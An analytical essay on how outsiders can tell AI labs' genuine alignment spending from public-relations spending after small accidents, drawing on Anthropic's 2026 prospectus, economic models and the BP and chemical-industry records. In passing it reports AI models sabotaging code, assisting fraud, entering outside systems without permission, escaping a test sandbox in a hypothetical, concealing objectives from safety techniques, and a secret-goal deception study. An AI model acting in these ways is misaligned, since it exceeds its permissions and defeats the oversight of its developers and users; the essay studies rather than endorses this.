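# How to tell alignment spending by AI labs from public-relations spending

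## What counts as alignment work, and what counts as public relations

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They spend money, staff time and computing power on work they call safety. Some of that work makes AI systems more likely to do what their developers intend, some mainly improves what customers, regulators and journalists think of the lab, and much of it does both. Outsiders usually see too little to tell how much of the work serves each purpose. They most want to know just after a public failure, when a lab also has the strongest reason to be seen spending on safety.

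### Where the money goes

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of a lab's costs because the company published a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before offering shares to the public. Its biggest expense is compute, which means the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train models and run them for customers (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they took $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, compared with $2.38 billion on serving customers.

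Labs also spend money on staff, work with outside bodies, and communications. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment to study AI's economic and social effects with governments. Other labs' outside spending includes grants to academics and independent research groups. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's advertising bill rose from $33 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025. The 2025 bill was about 2% of what the company spent on compute that year, and Anthropic attributes the rise to media and public relations for product launches, so the advertising line is a poor place to look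 for money spent on appearing safe.

Safety isn't one of the main cost lines either. Tom's Hardware lists three: the cost of serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Whatever Anthropic spends on safety must sit somewhere inside those, presumably for the most part in research, and at any lab the word can cover at least six different jobs:

- Alignment research looks for ways to make a model pursue the goals its developers gave it, and for ways to detect when it doesn't.
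- Testing for dangerous abilities measures whether a model could, say, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.
- Filters against misuse block requests and answers of that sort.
- Security keeps thieves away from the model and from the lab's own systems.
- Legal compliance produces the reports and procedures that laws require.
- Policy work tries to influence what those laws say.

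"Safety spending" means all of this, plus anything else a lab labels as safety. Only part of it is alignment work, but the rest isn't necessarily public relations. For example, a data-centre guard does a useful job that has little to do with how the model behaves and nothing to do with publicity.

### Four kinds of spending

Alignment work makes AI systems more likely to act as their developers intend, or tests whether they do. For example, researchers give a coding model a task in which it could sabotage the program, count how often it does, and then change the training to make sabotage less frequent.

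Public-relations spending has its effect on what outsiders believe about the lab. A television advertisement about the company's careful culture is the plain case.

Capability work makes models able to do more. A longer training run that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems belongs here.

Joint spending is a single expense that serves at least two of four purposes: alignment, capability, sales and reputation. For example, labs commonly pay people to compare pairs of answers from a model, then train the model towards the answers they preferred. This makes the model better at following instructions and also makes it a better product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the company's whole business in roughly these terms. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relays his argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand,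 and that avoiding disaster requires such models too.

If he is right, the market will pay for quite a lot of alignment work. A separate question is whether a given expense is additional, meaning that the lab would not have made it for commercial or legal reasons alone. Fixing a bug that makes a coding assistant delete customers' files is alignment work, but any competent software company would do it. Holding back a finished model for two months to run tests that no customer or law requires is additional, unless the delay itself is good for business. Anyone judging safety spending needs to know both what the money did and whether the lab would have spent it anyway.

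### A study that is good research and good publicity

Anthropic's researchers have reported that increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests. Reuters reports that these findings reached the public and raised fears that companies may lose control of the systems they are racing to sell. It also notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the virtuous AI company.

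How should anyone class a study like that? It is plainly alignment work, since finding out whether models act as intended is half of the definition. Developers can't fix a behaviour that they don't know about, and once the study is public, other labs can look for the same behaviour in their own models. It is also publicity, and of an unusually persuasive sort. A company that publishes bad news about its own product gives people a reason to believe its good news. (The effect can go the other way too. Some readers will conclude that the lab is honest and others that it should stop.)

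Suppose, with invented figures, that such a study costs $2 million, of which $1.8 million goes to researchers and compute and $200,000 to a film, illustrations and press briefings. The $200,000 is public-relations spending. The $1.8 million serves both alignment and public relations, because the research also makes the film convincing and gives the lab something to show journalists. Invoices don't show how much of the $1.8 million to assign to each purpose.

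Even if we don't know why the lab paid for the study, it would help to know whether the lab changed its training because of the result, whether researchers elsewhere managed to repeat the test, and whether the lab also publishes dull findings or only those that make a good story.

### Why effect matters more than motive

The natural way to separate the two kinds of spending is to ask whether the lab means it. There are good reasons not to.

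People can do useful things for the sake of appearances. *Safetywashing* gives the example of hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Hotels save on laundry and look green, but the essay suggests that the signs probably still help the environment a little. Similarly, a lab might hire twenty able alignment researchers purely to have something to announce. If they find a flaw in the training method and the lab corrects it, the next model's behavior improves as much as it would have if the hiring had been sincere.

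The opposite failure is less obvious, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same title as the essay, provides evidence that it can happen. The researchers gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighting that made the models differ most. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results. They then checked whether benchmarks meant to measure safety ranked the models in the same order.

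Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences largely rose with general capability. The rank correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions graded by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Tests of capability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A team could sincerely spend a year raising its model's MT-Bench score and achieve roughly what a bigger model would have achieved anyway. Sincerity and a plausible argument offer little protection against this, because Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would turn out to be distinct from capability.

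This evidence comes from models that date from 2024 or earlier. A correlation across models doesn't prove that any particular piece of training was useless, and a test of which answers people like is very different from a test for sabotage. But the evidence is enough to show that a well-meant safety budget can pay for something that would have happened anyway.

Another difficulty with motive is that a lab has more than one. A researcher may propose a project out of worry about dangerous models, the communications team may back it for the headlines, and the finance director may approve it because a large customer asked for it. Formal statements of purpose don't resolve this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of advanced AI. Readers can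 learn something about the company from this, but very little about why it spent any particular million dollars. What a lab says about its motives also depends on the audience. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because a company that addresses investors wants to sound normal. A company addressing a worried public after an accident would be tempted to exaggerate that willingness.

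Still, evidence about motive helps to predict effect, particularly when the effect is years away. A lab that spends for reputation will probably prefer visible projects to useful ones, and will probably lose interest when press coverage ends. The best evidence of motive is whether the lab kept funding the work after that point, and whether it also paid for work that nobody outside would ever see.

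### What a small accident is

A small accident is an incident that becomes public and embarrasses a lab but does limited harm. In 2026, models from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, entered outside systems without permission.

When a near miss stays secret, whatever the lab spends afterwards is unlikely to be public relations, because it has no audience to reassure. Suppose a model under test gets out of its sealed environment overnight, an engineer notices in the morning and shuts it down, and nobody outside the company hears of it. The technical lesson may be identical to that of a public accident, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing what the lab spends in response. If someone leaks the near miss, it becomes a small public accident.

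After a disaster, courts, regulators and victims take over many of the lab's decisions because the harm is so great. The lab may still advertise, but it no longer has much say in what it must spend or on what. After a small accident, people are watching but the lab can choose almost freely how to respond. It can satisfy them with real repairs, a good announcement or a mixture of the two.

### The word "safetywashing"

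Safetywashing is presenting work as safety work when it does little or nothing for safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 July. People sometimes date the word to a similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. It may be older than both posts, since one commenter under Scholl's essay remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

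The term "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which Scholl illustrates with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warns that the figures come from a book hostile to the company. Scholl's AI example is a start-up that was training models to operate all software with a programming interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted to knowing nothing about it beyond the company's website.

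The main objection to the term "safetywashing" is that it can mean little more than that the accuser would have chosen different safety work. There is no agreed measure of progress on AI safety, whereas an oil company's emissions can be measured at least roughly, and competent people disagree about which dangers are real. For example, a researcher who thinks talk of human extinction is far-fetched might work instead on medical systems that misdiagnose patients. She is making AI safer in the ordinary sense, but someone who thinks extinction is the only risk worth spending money on can accuse her of safetywashing.

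The objection is right about how people can use the word, but the word is still useful when a critic specifies the spending in question, what the lab claimed it would achieve, and the evidence that it achieved little. The researcher on medical systems could easily answer a charge in that form, while a company that relabels an ordinary training run as safety research could not. The result also depends on how strict the definition is. Ren and colleagues count it as safetywashing when people present a technique as safety research even though it doesn't improve safety *disproportionately*, compared with a model's other properties. Work that improves safety and capability equally fails that standard. Under the looser definition above, the same work is joint spending, and it becomes misleading only when the lab presents the whole cost as a sacrifice for safety.

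### Why outsiders struggle to tell them apart

Joint spending is the hardest problem, because better disclosure alone wouldn't remove it. Someone would still have to choose an allocation rule, which sets how much of the joint spending counts as alignment work, and that choice can greatly change the total. If a lab spends $100 million on training that makes its model both more obedient and more useful, it can report $100 million of alignment work, or $50 million, or only the few million that alignment researchers added to a training run the company was going to do anyway. A lab could argue for any of these figures without falsifying its accounts.

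Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because outsiders judge a lab by the alignment work they can see and recognise. That includes papers and public test results, but mostly excludes internal monitoring, failed experiments and decisions not to train certain kinds of model. Labs have some decent reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a lab catches a misbehaving model could help someone get around the controls. They also have commercial reasons. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware reports that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. If outsiders can't see that split, they have little hope of identifying the alignment work within the research portion.

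The last difficulty is that alignment work can take a long time to show results. Labs can measure the return on commercial spending every quarter. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, for example, rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Alignment work has no equivalent measure. Much of it concerns models that don't exist yet, so a method for detecting sabotage may get its real test only when a far more capable model has both the opportunity and the skill to hide what it is doing. In the meantime people rely on benchmarks, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. A year without incidents doesn't show that a lab's alignment work is effective either, because a lab whose alignment work is worthless can also go a year without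 one.

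## What a lab gains from visible safety spending after a small accident

After an embarrassing accident, a lab wants to regain people's confidence. People can only respond to what they notice, so announcing safety spending has an advantage over fixing the problem. The size of that advantage depends on who is watching and how much of the fix they would see.

### Who reacts, and what they can see

Business customers have the most direct power over a lab because they can leave. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two of them bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so those two customers may have accounted for more than $6 billion of it. A business customer can see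 how the product behaves in its own offices, the lab's published test results, and the promises in its contract, but not how the lab trains its models. Anthropic tells investors that people who use its chatbot, Claude, on their own often go on to recommend it at work, so bad press that puts off individual users can eventually reduce business sales too.

Regulators and legislators see the reports they are legally entitled to and hear often from the labs' lobbyists. A lab that appears to be fixing its own problems gives them a reason not to intervene, which could be worth more to the lab than any single contract. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports the sceptical view that the big AI firms have been asking for regulation that amounts to self-regulation.

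Recruits read the research papers and ask friends who already work at the lab. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that OpenAI once hired a lot of talent because of its nonprofit structure, and that Anthropic now does the same by saying what safety-minded people want to hear. Samin adds that dozens of Anthropic's staff work on capabilities because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. He is a critic and gives no source for the number, but if he is even partly right, a reputation for safety also helps a lab staff its capabilities work.

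Investors can see Anthropic's accounts, share price and risk warnings, but its prospectus doesn't state how much it spends on safety. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, praised the company for its "unique set of disclosures". So candour about danger can please an investor who can't check what the company does about it. Unhappy investors can do little except sell, because the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

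The lab's own staff see the most, including whether the alignment team got the compute it asked for and whether anyone seriously considered delaying the next release. They are also expensive to lose, since each Anthropic employee corresponds to more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue, a figure thezvi takes from the filing. A lab can't easily reassure these people with a press release, and some of them will talk to the recruits.

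### Safety as a selling point and as a cost

Anthropic has a lot to gain from looking careful. In its prospectus, it treats its "safety-focused positioning" as attractive to customers and its precautions as something that could slow its growth. On the cover pages, it presents even its unusual ownership structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety.

Anthropic warns investors that its founders may make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term. It also warns that some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". Real repairs like these can be expensive enough to require a warning to investors, unlike a press release.

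A principled stand can also drive customers away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company tells investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal may have impressed other customers, but nobody has published figures on how many customers it impressed or drove away.

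These statements deserve moderate weight. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warnings show that Anthropic thinks these effects are possible, but they don't show how large the effects are.

### A worked example of the choice

Suppose a lab has one million dollars to spend in the weeks after a small accident and cares only about its own profit. (The figures that follow are invented to show how the choice works. They aren't estimates for any lab.)

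If the lab spends the million on visible activity, such as advertisements and a well-publicised safety summit, it keeps business worth *r* that would otherwise have left. Spending it on alignment work keeps only *r* × *s*, where *s* is the share of that work outsiders can observe, but also cuts the chance of a disaster by *q*. A disaster would cost the lab *L*, so the cut is worth another *q* × *L* on average.

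Return on visible activity = *r*

Return on alignment work = *rs* + *qL*

Visible activity is the better buy when *r*(1 − *s*) > *qL*

The left side of the last line is the goodwill the lab gives up by doing work people can't see. The right side is the lab's own saving from a smaller chance of disaster.

If *r* = $1.2 million, *s* = 0.5, *q* = 1 in 100,000 and *L* = $20 billion, the forgone goodwill is $0.6 million and the saving is $0.2 million, so the lab gains more from publicity. The other two rows of the table each change one of these numbers.

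| Case | *r*(1 − *s*) | *qL* | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | Visible activity |
| *s* = 0.9 | $0.12 million | $0.2 million | Alignment work |
| *L* = $1 trillion | $0.6 million | $10 million | Alignment work |

With the starting figures, alignment work returns a total of $0.8 million, which is less than it costs. A lab that cared only about profit wouldn't fund it, so any alignment work a lab does fund is spending beyond what profit would justify. When outsiders can see 90% of the work, the return rises to $1.28 million, and a lab would fund it for profit alone. The public gets the same research in both cases, but the lab gives up money only in the first.

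The result depends heavily on *L*, which can't exceed what the company is worth. At the price of its share offering in November 2026, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. A disaster with an *L* of $1 trillion would nearly wipe out a company of that size. One with an *L* of $20 billion is closer to a large settlement and a cancelled product. Victims bear whatever the lab can't pay, and how much of the rest they can recover depends on liability law.

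Insurance would normally lower *L* by passing some of the loss to an insurer, but Anthropic warns that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lack of cover should keep the company's attention on disasters that would ruin it, but gives it no further reason to limit the harm beyond that point. thezvi similarly remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. An investor choosing between them can sensibly ignore that outcome.

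In the trillion-dollar case, a large lab would always choose alignment work if its managers trusted the value of *q*. With *L* at $1 trillion and the other figures unchanged, alignment work breaks even when a million dollars cuts the chance of disaster by 6 in 10 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a finance director who suspects that the true figure is zero will prefer the advertisement.

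### Why an accident changes the answer

Before the accident, few customers are thinking of leaving over safety, so reassurance can't save much business. Suppose *r* is only $0.3 million. With the other starting figures, visible activity's advantage of $0.15 million is smaller than the saving of $0.2 million, so alignment work is the better of the two, though neither covers its cost. The day after the accident, customers call to ask what happened. If *r* rises to $1.2 million, visible activity becomes the better buy.

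After a small accident, a lab can switch to preferring publicity even if the possible disaster is unchanged and no one there has become more cynical. The loss from a disaster, *L*, depends on what the models can do, where people use them and how much the company has to lose, and a small accident may not change any of these. *L* could even fall, since a lower share price leaves the owners with less to lose.

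The formula is linear, so it gives every million the same effect. Taken literally, $100 billion of alignment work would cut the chance of disaster by 100 percentage points, which is absurd. The tenth advertisement also reassures fewer people than the first. The formula is therefore only useful for thinking about the next million, and a real lab would probably buy both alignment work and advertising.

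The comparison also omits the possibility of another small accident. Suppose one would cost the lab $500 million in lost business, and a million dollars of alignment work makes it less likely by 1 in 1,000. The work is then worth another $0.5 million, which raises the right side of the comparison from $0.2 million to $0.7 million, and alignment work comes out ahead. This may be the best commercial argument for a real repair, because customers who have just accepted an assurance will be angrier the second time. But it applies only to work that prevents accidents outsiders would notice, so it doesn't support research on how a much more capable model might hide its intentions.

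Finally, the formula includes only the lab's losses. If other people would lose fifty times as much as the lab in a disaster, cutting the risk is worth fifty times as much to them. A lab whose leaders care about those losses will spend more on alignment than the formula predicts.

### When spending is a believable signal

Customers can't see how careful a lab is, but they may be able to infer it from what the lab spends money on. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out when this kind of inference succeeds. In his main example, employers can't tell able workers from less able ones when hiring. If education is easier for able workers, they may find it worth getting a degree when the others don't, and employers can then use the degree to tell them apart. The signal works because a degree is harder for less able workers to get, so it wouldn't be enough for the degree to be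 expensive for everyone.

Suppose that being believed after an accident is worth $50 million to a lab (again an invented figure). An advertising campaign costs $5 million whether the lab is careful or careless, so both kinds of lab buy one and the public learns nothing. Now suppose that each lab could instead let outside examiners inspect its training records and publish whatever they find. The inspection costs either lab $10 million, but the careless lab would also lose perhaps $100 million in business over the findings. Only the careful lab will agree to it, so customers can infer which lab is careful. They would still learn nothing from a $40 million advertising campaign, which costs four times as much as the inspection, because the careless lab could profitably run it too.

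Promises are awkward signals because they usually become a burden only later. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a pledge never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safeguards. Memorandum, a newsletter, calls this pledge central to how the company distinguished itself from its rivals. Anthropic removed it in February 2026. The new policy triggers a pause only if the company leads the field and sees a material risk of catastrophe. The old pledge could help attract customers and staff for more than two years, and the company could rewrite it when it threatened to become a burden. That doesn't prove bad faith, since a promise may become unwise when rivals haven't made the same one. But customers who took the 2023 pledge as strong evidence gave it too much weight.

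In the basic example of Spence's theory, education sorts workers correctly but doesn't make them any better at their jobs, so it is otherwise a waste. A lab might similarly commission an expensive inspection that truthfully shows it is careful but doesn't make any model safer. That would be public-relations spending, even though the impression it gave was accurate.

### The work nobody measures

Once outsiders reward a lab for visible safety work, it has a reason to move effort away from work they can't see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied people who do several tasks for an employer who can measure only some of those tasks well. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a bonus for the measurable ones draws effort from the others. In a standard example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may teach to the test and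 neglect curiosity or clear writing. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though a bonus would raise the scores.

Customers, regulators and the press reward a lab much as an employer rewards a worker, and after an accident they in effect offer a large bonus for visible safety work. That work competes with less visible safety work when, for example, a researcher spends the month preparing a public demonstration instead of looking for the next flaw. But a test that the lab publishes can also guide its engineers, and then a reward for publishing produces more of both kinds of work.

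The theory suggests two remedies. Outsiders can be harder to impress, which lowers *r*, or they can get a better view of alignment work, which raises *s*. But a lab can also raise *s* by choosing showier projects. The project in the starting case returned $0.8 million. A project that outsiders can see almost all of (*s* = 0.9), but that cuts the risk by only 1 in a million, returns $1.08 million in goodwill and $0.02 million in avoided losses, for a total of $1.1 million. The lab prefers this second project, although it does a tenth as much to prevent a disaster. Someone who measured only how much of the lab's alignment work was visible would count the choice as an improvement.

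Labs may also find it harder to tell which safety projects work. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. If a lab can't tell which projects worked, its managers will be tempted to judge them by how the public received them.

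### Can reputation pull the whole industry up?

A more hopeful account of reputation is usually called the "race to the top". In this account, one lab behaves carefully and prospers, its customers begin to expect the same care from everyone, and rivals must copy it or lose sales. Amodei has made closely related claims. He believes Anthropic has shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", Observer reports. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said the goal was to make the industry better whether or not Anthropic was winning (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

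The argument depends on a safety-minded lab building advanced models itself, which Anthropic has long maintained it must do. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an Anthropic research project involving a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. They could hardly have done this without a capable model, but that doesn't mean a lab must also sell the model or try to have the best one.

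In the worked example, a race to the top would raise *s* for every lab. If one lab publishes the results of a sabotage test and large customers start asking for them, its rivals will have to run the test too. This could do a lot of good where customers know what to ask for. It does very little for work that customers can't see or don't understand, and there the labs may just compete to look better.

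The evidence so far is mixed. When Amodei called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined him, which is roughly what the theory predicts. But agreeing required little of them, and ten days later Anthropic released what it called its best and most powerful model yet. thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept outside evaluators inside the company, but not to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. One lab's restraint evidently hasn't been enough to make restraint the commercial norm. Nobody knows what the other labs would have done without Anthropic's example, so critics can't show that it achieved nothing.

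### Does profit bend all of it?

Some critics disagree with the hopeful account and think commercial pressure will eventually distort any safety work a lab does voluntarily. The sums involved make this plausible. Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The company must pay many of its suppliers whether or not it uses the computers. At that rate, about $12 billion would come due during a two-month pause in which the lab released nothing new. Existing products would still earn money, but a two-month pause is a very large request for a safety team to make.

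*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of having already weakened its safety policy, including by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses and reducing its protection against insider threats. The post also accuses the company of opposing strong regulation while trying to appear supportive of it, and concludes that the company's real purpose is commercial and strategic.

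Anthropic's defenders can point out that public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so the founders are free to sacrifice profit. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that after the share offering Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". The Pentagon dispute is better evidence than this promise because the company risked real business rather than drop its restrictions, though the dispute concerned how people may use the models, not alignment work. Still, voting control protects the founders only from shareholders, and the company can lose customers or fall behind rivals.

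The critics go too far in saying "all." In the worked example, a lab that cares only about profit would still fund alignment work if customers could see it or if the lab itself would bear a very large loss. The critics' argument is strongest where neither condition holds, which unfortunately includes much of the research on dangers that are some years away.

### Is talk of danger a form of advertising?

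Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies draw attention to enormous future dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. He sees this as a new tactic, unlike that of American cigarette companies, which responded to evidence of harm in 1953 by calling for more research. He argues that it also makes AI companies seem like the only people who can control what they have built. He notes that executives who signed a call in March 2023 for a pause on new models didn't pause. By that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

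This sequence of events is suggestive, but it doesn't establish why the executives spoke as they did. People were warning that AI might destroy humanity long before labs had products to sell. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has written that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he puts the chance above 10% within the decade. The State of AI, which reports his remarks, also observes that for five years Anthropic could discuss the subject with unusually little downside, and that doing so helped to distinguish its product. A lab's warnings can be sincere and also be good advertising.

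The prospectus tests the theory that warnings of catastrophe are advertising, because it is written for potential buyers of the shares. Nearly a third of it covers risks, but thezvi finds that it mentions extinction only briefly and plays down the danger. If such warnings reliably raised the share price, we would expect more of them. The theory may fit legislators and journalists better than it fits investors.

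After a small accident, a lab can benefit from talking about danger. A lab that says "Our model broke into another company's computers" admits a failure, but it also tells customers that the model is skilled enough to do it. If the lab responds with a grave essay about the power of future AI, it may turn the failure into a demonstration of the model's ability. The essay could be entirely accurate, but it doesn't repair anything, so it counts as visible activity in the worked example.

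### What a lab can learn from an accident

The accident may change what the lab thinks as well as what outsiders think. This is the best reason to expect real repairs, because managers act on their own estimate of *q* and an accident gives them new information about it.

Suppose that managers are 90% confident that their system for catching misbehaving models works. If it works, the chance of a public accident in a given year is 2%. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. Then an accident happens. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that the system is broken rises from 10% to about 53%:

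(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53

Alignment work is worth more when the system is broken. Say a million dollars of it cuts the chance of a disaster by 5.5 in 100,000 if the system is broken and by 0.5 in 100,000 if it works. Before the accident, the average reduction was 1 in 100,000, as in the worked example. The accident makes it more likely that the system is broken, which raises the average to about 3.1 in 100,000. With *L* still at $20 billion, *qL* rises from $0.2 million to about $0.63 million, just above the $0.6 million of goodwill it is compared with. A lab that learns this much from its accident will narrowly prefer alignment work, even while customers are demanding reassurance.

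Managers might just as easily draw the opposite lesson. A small accident does little harm, so someone will say that the company contained it and that the safeguards worked. That is true if the monitoring system raised the alarm and an engineer cut off the model's access. But if the model stopped because it had finished what it was doing, the lab was lucky, and a manager who counts the accident as a success will lower the estimate of *q* when they should raise it.

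## What other industries did after accidents

Oil, chemical and nuclear companies have also had to choose between fixing problems and reassuring the public, and researchers have measured some of the results. The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people, and BP's Deepwater Horizon well released about 206 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the closest of these cases to a small accident, because it frightened the country but did little harm outside the plant.

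### BP's green advertising

Between 2000 and 2008, BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a new sun-shaped logo and advertisements about its care for the environment. By 2008, a third of the people in one marketing survey thought of BP as a green brand. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, an official commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of the decisions that had raised the risk had also saved time and money.

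In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014) measured how drivers reacted to the 2010 BP oil spill. They calculated margins at 5,526 American petrol stations by subtracting the wholesale price of fuel from the pump price, then compared BP stations with stations in areas where BP had none. In May 2010, the first full month after the spill, the margin at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, about 18% of a typical station's mark-up. Over the five months until officials declared the well dead, the average fall was 1.1 cents, and sales to drivers with a business fuel card fell by 4.2%. Prices then recovered, but sales stayed lower for the rest of the year.

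Drivers punished BP, but mildly. A station that sold 100,000 gallons in May would have lost $2,900 from the lower margin. Independent dealers own or lease most American stations, so some of the punishment presumably fell on people who had nothing to do with the well.

The researchers then checked whether BP lost less where it had advertised more. BP might have advertised most in places that already liked it, so they used only the differences in advertising that came from election calendars. Political advertisements crowd out other kinds, and the law fixes election dates years ahead, so cities with more elections saw fewer BP advertisements for reasons unrelated to residents' views of BP. Barrage and colleagues estimated that an extra $3.6 million of earlier advertising in a city's media market reduced the price fall by 1.44 cents a gallon. This is more than the whole average fall, but $3.6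 million is also more than twice the $1.64 million that the average market had received over the nine years.

The campaign seems to have protected BP more in areas with more hybrid cars, more members of environmental groups and other signs of green tastes, so it may have worked best on the people with the most reason to be angry. BP lost about 6% of its share of stations in markets where it had advertised little, and had no detectable loss where it had advertised heavily. The researchers call the result on station share only suggestive, and they found no protective effect on fuel-card sales.

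The old advertisements may have helped BP by persuading drivers that the accident was bad luck and not negligence. The researchers favour this explanation, which comes from Minor and Morgan's (2011) account of good works as insurance. Drivers who believed the campaign might instead have felt betrayed and punished BP more. The researchers didn't measure what drivers believed, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

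Whatever the mechanism, the effect weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. In the earlier example, a million dollars of alignment work was worth $0.5 million to a lab because it reduced the chance of losing $500 million in business. If years of advertising had already halved that possible loss, the same work would be worth only $0.25 million. Barrage and colleagues conclude that companies may have reason to buy green advertising without investing in environmental care, and suggest penalties and taxes as the remedy. Customers' goodwill toward BP didn't reduce its $4 billion criminal settlement with the US government.

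The advertising that protected prices had run years before the spill. BP also began an apology campaign in June 2010, but the evidence that advertising during the spill helped is a weak association with fuel-card sales. Similarly, a lab's long record of careful-sounding publicity may protect it more than anything it announces in the week after an accident.

### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Bhopal accident caused much of the decline. The plant belonged to Union Carbide, but polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so every company's reputation suffered. In October 1989 the industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme consisted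 of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

Reputation was an open motive. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the National Academies, points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. A programme with that motive can still be substantive, but this one was easy to treat as cosmetic because its codes specified procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and after a decade the association had never expelled one for failing.

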